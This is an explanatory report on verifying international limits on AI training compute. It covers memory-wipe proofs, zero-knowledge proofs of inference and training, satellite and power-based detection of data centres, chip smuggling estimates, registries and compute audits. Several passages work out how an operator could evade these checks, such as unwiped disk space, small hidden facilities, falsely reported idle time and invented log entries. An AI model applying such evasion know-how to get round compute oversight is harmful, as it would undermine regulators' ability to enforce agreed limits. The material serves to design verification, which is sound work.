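### Wiping what a rack has learned

Regular memory wipes would interrupt such a run. The operator overwrites everything stored in the rack or pod and then reloads only approved weights, which erases any training progress the operator has not already sent out. With daily wipes, the pod of 128 chips could perform only about 4.4 × 10²¹ FLOP before training had to start again.

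The operator could try to save the changes elsewhere and bring them back after the wipe. The cap lets through 864 gigabytes in a day, which is most of a full update, so the inspector would want wipes more than once a day. With hourly wipes, only 36 gigabytes can get out between wipes. One hour's changes might compress to that size, but each wipe returns the rack to the approved weights. The operator therefore has to bring back all the changes since the start of the run, and these become harder to compress as they accumulate.

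The inspector also needs evidence that the wipe took place. Computer scientists developed proofs of erasure partly to clear malware from cheap devices. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) reported the first measurements of several such methods. It found the methods feasible, though they could take several seconds on slow devices, and none was best in every setting.

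AI racks have far more memory, and the engineering company Amodo Design has started to adapt the idea to them. *Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, describes the company's method. The operator's machine fills its memory with numbers that look random. The inspector then asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations and sets a deadline so short that the machine has to read the answers from memory. If the machine has kept anything else in that space, some of the answers will be missing.

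Sending enough random numbers over the network to fill a rack's roughly 500 terabytes would take nearly three hours on a 400-gigabit link, so Amodo's software generates them inside the machine from a short seed. It calculates each number from several earlier ones, so a cheat who deletes a number must redo a long chain of calculations to recover it. Amodo assumed a deadline of one millisecond, in which its test processor could do about 41,000 of these calculations. The software therefore uses only numbers that would take at least 65,536 calculations to recover.

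This security requires a lot of extra computation. In one configuration, filling 130 gibibytes (about 140 gigabytes) of memory meant calculating about 2,000 numbers for each one kept, and would have taken 61 hours. Dividing the memory into smaller pieces and filling them in parallel was much faster.

### The problem with disks

Amodo first tried the method on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card. Amodo wiped more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of memory, along with an attached drive. The roughly 100 megabytes left could still hold about fifty of the 2-megabyte add-ons.

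The disk was the bottleneck in wiping a server with NVIDIA H200 chips. It was supposed to write 4,000 megabytes per second but slowed sharply after about 12 gigabytes, and took more than an hour and a half to fill one terabyte. samdorey estimates that wiping a newer GB200 system with 15 terabytes of storage would take about 24 hours. Amodo has not wiped such a system, and the estimate assumes that the disks fill one after another.

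A day-long wipe might still miss a lot of storage. Solid-state drives have spare space that the operating system cannot reach, but an operator who rewrites a drive's internal software could store data there. By one reading of Amodo's figures, more than 100 terabytes across a full rack would go unwiped, enough to hold a hundred copies of the trillion-weight model. Amodo's target is to leave less than 1 gibibyte unwiped.

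The simplest remedy is to keep disks out of the racks. Without them, samdorey estimates that it would take 43 minutes to wipe a GB200 compute tray, a unit that slides into a rack. The estimate includes a correction for part of the security requirement that Amodo's first calculation left out. Approved weights could be kept in separate storage and reloaded over a fast connection after each wipe. One 43-minute wipe a day would take up 3 per cent of the rack's time, but a wipe after every hour of work would take up 42 per cent.

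Another suggestion is for the inspector's servers to fill the racks with random data over the backend network. A GB200 rack has about 30 terabytes of memory, not counting its disks, and one 400-gigabit link could fill that memory in ten minutes. Whatever the method, all the memory must be full at the same moment, or the operator can move data from one part to another during the wipe. Network switches have memory too, and Amodo has not yet worked out how to wipe it.

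The safety research organisation FAR.AI reports in *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) that Mauricio Baker of RAND proposed using erasure proofs, or similar challenges to a chip's memory, as a basis for proving what a data centre is doing. This approach is appealing because it might not require new hardware in the data centre.

### Proving a computation without showing it

Memory wipes and limits on data flow restrict what the chips can achieve but don't identify the program they ran. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model turned a particular input into a particular output, without revealing the model's weights.

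It seems odd that anyone could check a long calculation without repeating it, but a simple case shows how. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose the operator reports that table A times table B equals table C, and each table has n rows and n columns. Repeating the calculation takes about n³ multiplications. The inspector can instead choose a random column of n numbers, r, and check whether:

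A × (B × r) = C × r

This takes about 3n² multiplications. For n = 10,000, that is 300 million instead of a trillion. If C is wrong, a random r almost always exposes the error, provided the inspector draws r from a large enough range of numbers.

The inspector in this example can see all three tables. To keep them secret, the operator first registers a commitment to them, then uses cryptography to show that the hidden numbers would pass this kind of check. Checking still takes little computation, but the operator has to do far more computation than the original multiplication required.

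### FlashProve

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2 November 2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype for large models. Anthropic built it with collaborators at the universities EPFL and MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. The operator registers a commitment to the model's weights, then produces a proof that the committed model generated each answer.

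The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters that uses about 17 billion of them for each token. The proving work depends on the 17 billion, and the software loads the weights a section at a time, so one NVIDIA H100 chip is enough. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives these measurements:

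| Task | Cost |
|---|---|
| Registering the weights | 39 minutes, good for about 16 million requests |
| Producing proofs | 1 second per 110 tokens |
| Storing the proof of a 1,024-token request | 18.78 megabytes |
| Checking that proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 on one |
| Chip time compared with ordinary inference | About 72 times as much, or 94 times at the heaviest load |

FlashProve handles 24 requests in under four minutes, or about nine seconds each. According to Peigné and colleagues, one of the fastest earlier systems took almost 15 minutes to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. The two systems ran on different hardware.

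The overhead figure needs some care because, as Razzaq (2026) notes in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, the proofs used a version of Maverick with 4-bit weights, while the ordinary inference used 8-bit numbers. The speed of 110 tokens per second was also reached by proving requests in batches, and a single request ran at only 17. No request could exceed 1,024 tokens, which is far too short for most work by AI agents.

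An error in the proof system itself could also let an operator prove something false. The team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to establish that the protocol is sound. They also wrote a slow verifier in Lean, and its results matched those of the fast everyday verifier on every test proof. But Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all describe the same protocol. People still have to compare them by hand.

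Anthropic suggests that regulators could use such proofs to confirm that hardware is serving customers, as part of enforcing limits on the pace of AI development. A proof about one answer isn't enough, because the same chip may have spent the previous hour training. Proofs are more useful alongside a cap on data flow. If only text can leave a rack, and proofs show that an approved model produced it, the operator has little room to send weight updates disguised as answers.

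### Proving only a sample

An inspector doesn't need a proof of every answer. As with replay, a random sample of the committed records is enough. The extra computation is then:

extra cost = share of the work proved × overhead of proving it

At FlashProve's overhead of 72, proving one request in 1,000 would add 7.2 per cent to the computation, and proving one in a million would add 0.007 per cent. In Cankaya's example, the inspector replays 210 requests a day. If each were 1,024 tokens long and went to Maverick, one H100 could produce all the proofs in about 33 minutes, and the inspector could check them in 74 minutes on a single processor thread. Longer requests and larger models would take longer.

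Sampling could make even very slow proofs practical. In a test on tiny models earlier in 2026, a researcher found that proving a token took more than a million times as long as generating it. The proof reproduced the chip's exact rounding, which is awkward because most proof systems work with whole numbers. Converting the model to whole numbers made proving about ten times faster. But the converted model's predictions differed slightly from the original's, which left room to hide about 0.3 bits per token, much as a tolerance does in replay. In Cankaya's example, that comes to roughly 320 gigabytes a day.

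Even if a proof took a million times as much computation as the work it checked, proving one token in a billion would add only 0.1 per cent to the total. However, an operator who falsified a billion tokens would have a 37 per cent chance of escaping detection. At four bytes each, those tokens could carry 4 gigabytes, which is too little for a large model's weights but enough for 2,000 small add-ons.

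The scope of each proof also matters. A model generates every token from stored intermediate results for all the earlier text. If the text is 10,000 tokens long and the operator must prove the calculations for all of it, the 0.1 per cent becomes about ten times the original computation. The operator could instead commit to the stored results and prove only the final step. But these results take up tens of kilobytes or more per token, so a billion false steps could carry tens of terabytes of data.

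The operator can produce the proofs long after doing the work. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft on verification between rival states, proposes relying on replay until proofs become practical. Operators would seal their records now, so any forged records would have to be good enough to pass a future proof.

### Proofs of training

An inference proof covers forward passes through a model whose weights stay fixed. A training proof must also cover the backward pass and the change to every weight, and show that each step used the declared data and started from the weights that the previous step produced. Peigné and colleagues cite a system that takes about 250 seconds to prove a single step of training a small add-on for a 13-billion-parameter model. A full training run may have hundreds of thousands of much larger steps.

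They therefore propose proving only randomly chosen steps. Before training, the operator would commit to the dataset, the starting weights and a description of the model. During training, the chips would compute fingerprints of intermediate results, and network taps would record fingerprints of the traffic between machines. When the inspector chose a step, the operator would repeat it privately on its own chips. A proof program would then confirm that the repeated results matched the recorded fingerprints, and would recalculate randomly chosen entries. The inspector would not see the model or the data.

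This design would check the chips' arithmetic, including the rounding, rather than a whole-number approximation of it. The operator could also keep proving claims about the run as it continued, such as that its total computation was still below a legal limit. But spot checks within a step would almost certainly miss a single altered number.

Peigné and colleagues estimate that the system would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model, mostly because the chips would have to produce exactly repeatable results. They compare this with an earlier estimate that proofs would multiply the cost by about 500,000. The comparison is not quite fair, because the lower figure covers only the preparations during training and leaves out the cost of producing the proofs. The lower figure was also not measured on a working system.

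They expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months, until mid-2029, and they list 13 problems that researchers still have to solve. One arises in some large runs that split each layer of the model across several chips, where making the chips give repeatable results with existing software cuts the speed of their communication by 64 to 89 per cent.

The first proofs of training would not cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or traffic between chips in the same machine. They would also exclude models that use only some of their weights on each token, such as Llama 4 Maverick, the model Anthropic used to demonstrate proofs of inference.

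## Field observation: finding data centres and chips from outside

Memory wipes, proofs and replay apply only to chips the inspector already knows about. To find other chips from outside, an inspector can look for the building that houses them, the electricity it uses, or the chips themselves on their way from the factory to a buyer. Success depends mostly on size. Anyone who buys satellite images can follow the construction of a 100-megawatt data centre, but the chips needed to break the draft treaty's training limit within a year would fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

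### From FLOP to megawatts

The number of chips a run needs depends on how long the operator is willing to wait:

chips = FLOP ÷ (FLOP per second per chip × seconds)

One chip running at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the speed in the earlier examples, performs 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in three months and 1.3 × 10²² in a year. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) allows about 10 megawatts of power for 10,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, or one kilowatt each.

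| Size of run (FLOP) | Needed for three months | Needed for one year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 32 chips, 0.03 megawatts | 8 chips, 0.01 megawatts |
| 10²⁴ | 320 chips, 0.3 megawatts | 80 chips, 0.1 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 chips, 3 megawatts | 800 chips, 1 megawatt |
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 chips, 32 megawatts | 7,900 chips, 8 megawatts |
| 10²⁷ | 320,000 chips, 320 megawatts | 79,000 chips, 79 megawatts |

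Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would prohibit training only above 10²⁷ FLOP. That limit is 1,000 times the draft treaty's, so inspectors would have to find a facility 1,000 times larger.

### What is visible from above

AI chips give off so much heat that their cooling equipment usually stands outdoors, beside the building or on its roof. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI data centres, searches satellite images for the cooling units, which are rectangular with fans on top. Epoch AI's *Methodology* also lists a row of backup generators and an electrical substation as features that help distinguish a data centre from a warehouse or factory. Permits, which local governments often publish, are another source of evidence. The generators usually burn diesel, so the operator normally needs an air-quality permit, which gives their number and capacity.

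The search usually begins with a lead. For example, Epoch AI's researchers read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, looked through images of the county for newly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Searching a whole country for a data centre that nobody has mentioned is much harder.

Repeated satellite images of a known site can show when its buildings start running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia where workers began clearing land in October 2023. The researchers concluded that the first building was running by June 2025 because an image showed coloured streaks on some of its cooling fans. The satellite records different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves streaks. In May 2026 they saw the same streaks at a second building, with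 cars parked in front, and in August at a third. They now put the site at 170 megawatts, with computing capacity equal to 81,000 H100s.

That works out at 2.1 kilowatts for each H100's worth of computing, compared with 0.85 at Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. A hidden site with Huawei chips would therefore need more cooling and be easier to find. But Huawei was not hiding this site, since construction began with an official ceremony.

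Infrared images can help show whether a data centre is in use, because constant computing and cooling keep its temperature within a narrow range all day, but they are unlikely to show what it is used for. Scher and Thiergart warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that satellites probably cannot distinguish AI data centres from others, and that distinguishing training from inference would take power readings from inside the site.

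### Estimating power from cooling equipment

Epoch AI estimates a site's IT power, the electricity that the computers themselves can use, from its cooling equipment:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lights and power supplies. The researchers studied the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to estimate a cooling unit's capacity from its size and fans. At a Google building in Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model gave a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, and the figures in a permit imply about 212.

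Most estimates are less exact. Depending on how the operator runs it, a cooling unit may have twice or half the capacity that the model predicts. Where the researchers had another figure for comparison, such as one based on the number of chips, their estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of it. They expect 80 per cent of their IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site they put at 100 megawatts would usually have between 71 and 140. The model may be less accurate on new sites than in these comparisons, because the researchers adjusted it using the same reference data.

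Misidentified equipment can cause much larger errors. The researchers once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, and the model returned 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. They therefore check each estimate against other sources when they can. For OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave between 139 and 190 megawatts per building, and the researchers settled on 147.

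Epoch AI's latest count is 99 sites with a combined capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, including cooling and other overhead. In late November, when the count included 96 sites, Amazon's data centre for Anthropic in Indiana had the most IT power, at 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 had the most computing capacity, equal to 1.1 million H100s.

These figures describe capacity. Epoch AI says data centres typically use 60 to 80 per cent of it on average, because of idle time and maintenance. That would leave 200 to 400 megawatts unused at a 1,000-megawatt site. An operator who could use most of that for a hidden run might reach 10²⁷ FLOP within months without adding anything visible from above.

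### What Epoch AI cannot see

On 3 December, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put coverage in September at 44 per cent, across 86 sites. These figures are not detection rates, because the researchers generally start with the largest sites and leave out most that opened before 2024. Much of the missing capacity is therefore probably in data centres that nobody has tried to hide.

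Other gaps would matter more to an inspector. Epoch AI acknowledges that it may be missing many sites below 100 megawatts, which could add up to a lot of computing power. Some large sites also lack obvious cooling equipment. Amazon's standard design, for example, can house tens of thousands of AI chips with no fans visible from outside, though Epoch AI expects it to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space. Even a perfect analysis of a building may not reveal which company is using the chips, because cloud companies often keep their rental agreements secret.

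### Below ten megawatts

Koopmanschap and Barten looked for the size at which detection starts to fail. They cite a classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. The classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed the four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts.

Large cooling towers are economical only above 5 to 10 megawatts. A 10-megawatt AI data centre might cover 2,000 square metres, and only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings up to nine times that size have a cooling tower, so a building that small with a row of them stands out. At 1 megawatt, the operator can use the same kind of chillers as hospitals and supermarkets. A 0.1-megawatt site with 100 chips fits in a container cooled by ordinary air-conditioning units.

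Electricity records have the same weakness. Data centres draw power steadily day and night, unlike most offices and shops, but so do smelters, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. If 100 inspection teams each visited one site a day, they could check every data centre above 10 megawatts in two weeks at most, but checking all those above 0.1 megawatts would take 100 to 300 days. They would still miss any facility whose operator does not call it a data centre. Millions of ordinary businesses use about as much electricity as 100 AI chips, and an operator that generates its own power may not appear in a utility's records.

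The 10-megawatt boundary comes from a single public analysis with a small sample, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. It also applies only to operators who don't try to hide their sites. If an operator does try, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, though they think the larger one would be hard to hide. A facility of 100,000 chips could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days.

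### A smaller facility every year

Better algorithms do not reduce the number of chips needed for 10²⁴ FLOP, but they let a developer train a more capable model with the same computation. A regulator who wants to keep a particular dangerous ability out of reach must therefore keep lowering the limit. If algorithms become g times as efficient each year, the power needed after t years is:

power needed = power needed today ÷ gᵗ

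Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP today and algorithms become three times as efficient every year. A three-month run needs 32 megawatts now, 11 after one year and 3.6 after two. After five years, it needs 0.13 megawatts, little more than one container would use. In less than three years, the run would go from the range where satellites work well to the range where Clymer's classifier found nothing. More efficient chips would shorten that time, because the same computation would use less electricity and produce less heat.

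Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden facilities to fail before other parts of a verification system. When the limit falls, inspectors have more chips to monitor, but monitoring each known chip gets no harder. Training methods that need little communication would make the search harder still, because an operator could spread one run over several small buildings.

### Counting chips instead of buildings

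AI chips are easiest to count at the factory. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips, and three companies make the fast memory they need. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the chips' finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think this concentration makes it feasible to track every new AI chip, and they consider secret factories for frontier chips unrealistic for now.

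Chips sold in past years are a bigger problem. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips in its data to the company that owns them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China but not to a specific company, which leaves 3.4 million with smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten believe that further work would trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A million H100s could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in three days, although nothing suggests that one operator has them all.

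Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. An inspector with accurate records from these five companies could locate most of the world's AI chips.

### What smuggling cases reveal

The best evidence on chips that escape tracking comes from American export controls, which have restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate that smugglers had moved computing capacity equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and a third of China's. The estimate excludes chips outside China that Chinese customers rent.

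The researchers combined two estimates. For the first, they added up the cases described in indictments and news reports, which came to about 282,000 H100s' worth of chips. They reduced this to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then increased it to allow for undetected smuggling, and arrived at a median of 530,000. For the second, they multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each might sell, and got 700,000.

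The agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because each has an interval that covers roughly a factor of ten. Most of the uncertainty in the first comes from the detection rate, which is the share of all smuggling that investigators have found. The true total is 1.25 times the known total if that rate is 80 per cent, and ten times if it is 10 per cent. The researchers chose a median of 25 per cent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two cases, neither proved in court, also make up almost nine-tenths of the known total.

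In the larger case, US prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. The indictment explicitly describes only $510 million worth as reaching China. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* reports that the accused allegedly faked documents and used dummy equipment to pass audits.

The other case was discovered because two counts of chips differed. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA chips, while NVIDIA's own inspection of Megaspeed's data centres found the equivalent of 86,000. The missing 50,000 may not have gone to China, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none did.

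Journalists found much of the rest by talking to people in the trade. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by the American think tank CNAS, cites reports by six news outlets and the arrest of three people in Singapore over servers worth $390 million. CNAS's median estimate is that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI estimates 169,000 for the same year, but the two estimates are not independent, because Epoch AI based its model of the grey market on the model CNAS had used.

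Public records have also revealed some cases of smuggling. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched six months of Chinese procurement records and found at least 56 restricted chips bought by universities and research institutes. It also identified 50 suspicious shipments worth $13.4 million, and says its findings almost certainly understate the problem. Such a search can prove that smuggling happens but finds only a tiny part of it.

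Trade statistics cover far more but are harder to interpret. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that in 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the difference would buy chips equivalent to about 180,000 H100s. But countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, and some of these servers may be the same ones the prosecutors describe.

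Many smuggled chips may be in ordinary Chinese data centres, where a treaty inspector would find them on the first visit. Small purchases are more worrying for an inspector. One seller told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and 300 H100s would reach the draft treaty's training limit in about 96 days.

### How much computing could stay hidden

In the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, the source of the AI 2040 scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029. In its analysis of covert work, the project assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, and that China handles the diversion and the United States the plan competently. It estimates with 80 per cent confidence that China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing without leaving unambiguous evidence.

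The scenario assumes the world will have the equivalent of about 200 million H100s by then, so the range is roughly 200,000 to 2.8 million. The project's median is 1.5 million, which is how many China could divert at the start, before any later search finds some of them.

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the plan, says that most chips are in giant data centres that use as much electricity as a city, and that investigators could trace most of the others through the customer records of companies such as NVIDIA and TSMC. According to the essay, these methods together would find about 98.5 per cent of existing chips. It adds that few new chips could go missing, because only a few companies design or make AI chips and both governments would send auditors to them.

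The estimate is a forecast, and the AI Futures Project says its members had different intuitions about it. It also depends on much better records than the public has now. Epoch AI estimates past smuggling at 3 per cent of world computing, and Koopmanschap and Barten think a million chips might remain unaccounted for, which is 5 per cent of the total they started from. Two governments with full access to sales records should be able to do better, but nobody has tried.

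Even at the low end of the range, 200,000 H100s running at the usual speed would reach the draft treaty's training limit in three and a half hours and 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks. The estimate therefore does not support the idea that outside observation could enforce such a limit. Plan A aims instead to keep any secret project far behind the monitored ones. It calculates that a project with so small a share of the world's chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. It would also restrict research on algorithms more tightly than the growth of computing, because a secret project could copy a better algorithm but not a data centre.

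### Registries and location checks

A chip registry records who owns each chip and where it is. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include one. In a case like Megaspeed's, if the registry listed 136,000 chips and only 86,000 were present, an inspector who asked to see ten at random would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If the owner had diverted only 100 of 100,000 chips, the inspector would need to check about 3,000 to have a 95 per cent chance. Inspectors must also test whether each chip is real, since the Supermicro case allegedly involved dummy equipment.

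Location checks would reduce the number of visits. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, the chip signs it with a built-in key and returns it, and the server measures the delay:

greatest possible distance = signal speed × delay ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. That may be enough to identify the country but not the building. An operator can delay the reply but cannot make it arrive faster than the signal can travel. The weakness is that anyone who extracts the chip's key can use it to reply from somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart describe the protocols as relatively straightforward but think current chips are probably not secure enough to prevent tampering.

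Both methods work only for chips in the registry. They would be most useful for new chips, since an owner who wanted to hide old ones could choose not to declare them.

### Informants and intelligence

People can reveal a facility too small to stand out in an image. Baker and colleagues argue that whistleblower programmes could work even if a developer split its work among small clusters. If each person who knows about a secret run has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a year, the chance of at least one report that year is 87 per cent with 200 people but only 18 per cent with 20. Small sites need fewer staff, so whistleblowing also becomes less reliable as facilities shrink, though perhaps more slowly than satellite imagery does.

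In the smuggling cases, several brokers described their own deals to reporters, which is some evidence that people in the trade will talk. However, they had little to fear, because selling the restricted chips is legal within China. Someone exposing a secret government project would take a far greater risk.

Inspectors could also ask the suppliers of cooling and power equipment who their customers are. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) notes that an operator might keep undeclared chips in a secret room of a declared data centre, where their cooling and electricity use would not stand out. Baker and colleagues suggest checking that a building matches its design, as nuclear inspectors do.

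Electronic eavesdropping is less promising because the distinctive traffic of a training run stays inside the building. Vibration or sound sensors can help with underground sites, but someone must place them nearby, so they are better for checking a suspected site than for searching a country.

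## Audit evidence: company compute accounts and cloud records

Satellite images and sales records can show how many chips a company has, but not how it used them. The company's own records can show that, because data centres log which jobs ran on which chips and for how long. An auditor can compare these logs with the chip time that was available, much as an accountant compares a shop's sales with its stock. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that computing power suits this kind of audit because inspectors can measure it and only a few companies have much of it.

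### Balancing the account

One chip available for one hour is a chip-hour. For any period, the auditor calculates:

unexplained chip-hours = owned + rented from others − rented to others − logged work − confirmed idle time

Each term in the compute account needs its own evidence. Invoices, serial numbers and an inspection of the racks establish which chips the company owns. For rented chips, the cloud provider's billing records are better evidence than the company's copies because the company cannot edit them. Idle time is harder to document because the company is claiming that the chips ran nothing, but the auditor can check that claim against power readings.

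*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) divides the auditor's work into two tasks. The first is to check that the compute the auditor can see was used as the company claims, and the second is to check that there is no more elsewhere. The formula helps with the second task only if the chip count is right. Perfect logs from Megaspeed's data centres, for example, would not have revealed that 50,000 imported chips were missing.

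Here is a small account for a company with 100,000 chips over two weeks, or 336 hours.

| Item | Millions of chip-hours |
|---|---|
| 90,000 chips owned | 30.24 |
| 10,000 chips rented from a cloud provider | 3.36 |
| Less logged work | −30.95 |
| Less confirmed idle time | −2.35 |
| Unexplained | 0.30 |

The gap is 0.9 per cent of the total and may have an innocent cause, such as broken chips or a crash in the logging software. The auditor multiplies the gap by the chips' speed to find the largest training run it could hide. At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, a chip-hour is 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the gap of 300,000 chip-hours comes to 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP. That is more than four times the draft treaty's limit on fine-tuning but less than half its limit on training.

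How much computation the gap could hide depends heavily on the assumed chip speed. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the figure Shavit used, the same gap could hide 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which exceeds the training limit too. An auditor should therefore assume the fastest speed the chips could plausibly sustain, regardless of the speed the declared work achieved.

The auditor also has to carry unexplained chip-hours over from one fortnight to the next, because an operator can pause a run and resume it. A gap of this size in every period would hide 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, even at the slower speed. To keep a year's hidden computation below 10²⁴ FLOP, the company would have to explain all but 0.08 per cent of its chip-hours, or all but 0.008 per cent if it had a million chips.

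Falsely reported idle time could conceal more computation than the gap. If the 2.35 million chip-hours reported as idle were actually in use, they could provide 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP of hidden computation in two weeks. Some computation could also be hidden when all chip-hours are accounted for, because a job may occupy a chip for an hour and use only half of its capacity.

### The proposal for verified disclosures

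In November, the AI Futures Project published a detailed plan for such accounts, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026). It proposes slowing AI development by limiting the share of computing that a company uses to make its models more capable. Companies would first have to show how they use their chips, in what the project calls verified compute allocation disclosures.

The company first logs every workload in a database, with the chip-hours, chip type and time. Entries for research jobs must also name the owner, identify the code and datasets, and link to any other jobs or AI agents the job started. For inference, the log records the model, the customer's or employee's access key, the number of tokens, and whether the output feeds into training. It also includes the text, unless the customer's contract bars the company from retaining data.

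Next, the company converts its different chips into a common unit, such as H100 equivalents. AI classifiers and people then sort the workloads into those that improve capabilities and those that don't. Capabilities work includes training better models, experimenting on algorithms, generating or filtering data, and any internal inference that helps with these. Work that improves both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities work. Dean and Larsen admit that they have no precise definition and that there are many edge cases. This is a reason for caution, because reviewers in the document trials often disagreed about relevance.

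The company also estimates its idle chips, including spares, broken machines and new racks that have not started work. In the proposal's example, the finished account looks like this:

| Use | Share of computing |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with results later used in training | 2% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
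| Other research and development | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

The company would publish an account like this perhaps every two weeks, including its method, its chip conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it had classed as non-capabilities work. A third-party auditor would then verify the disclosure.

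An earlier proposal, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* from August, describes what that auditor might need. Auditors would have extensive access inside the company, similar to that of privileged employees, and would check that computing declared as serving customers was really used for that. The project thought interviews with potential whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties were harsh, but preferred to have auditors as well.

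Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first include the disclosures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, and later move them into financial reports or another channel with real liability. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. At $3 a chip-hour, the 300,000 unexplained chip-hours in the example would cost $900,000 to rent, so even the maximum fine would hardly deter a company that wanted to use them secretly. Liability might still have some effect before anyone cheats. Dean and Larsen expect that chief executives and boards would check their own companies more carefully to avoid signing something false.

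### What an error of 6 per cent would allow

Dean and Larsen judge that the basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would put companies under strong pressure to cheat. They estimate that additional measures could let auditors limit the error to about 6 per cent even under that pressure.

The 6 per cent figure rests on Larsen and Dean's argument about possible attacks and defences, not on a trial audit in which someone hid work and auditors looked for it. In the blog version, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), they say they published quickly and are not very confident in any one detail.

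Whether a 6 per cent error is acceptable depends on the rule. The plan would cut the share of computing used for capabilities from 66 per cent to about 20 per cent. If the error is 6 per cent of all computing, a company that claimed 20 per cent might really be using 26 per cent. That would be a serious violation, but most of the slowdown would remain.

The same error is far too large for enforcing a limit on the size of a run. Six per cent of the 33.6 million chip-hours in the small account is 2 million, enough for 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in two weeks, or 7.5 × 10²⁵ in a year at the same rate. This method could not enforce the draft treaty's training limit, and it might not be able to enforce even a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP for a company with a few hundred thousand chips.

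The plan also does not require entries for research jobs to include the weights that each job started from. An auditor can add up total shares without this information, but an inspector enforcing a limit on individual runs needs it to recognise that ten jobs in ten different months were stages of one run.

### Missing and false entries

An operator can hide a job by leaving it out of the log or by recording it as a different one. An auditor who knows about the chips will find an omitted job's chip-hours unaccounted for. But if the operator records an invented job with the same chip-hours, the totals will still match.

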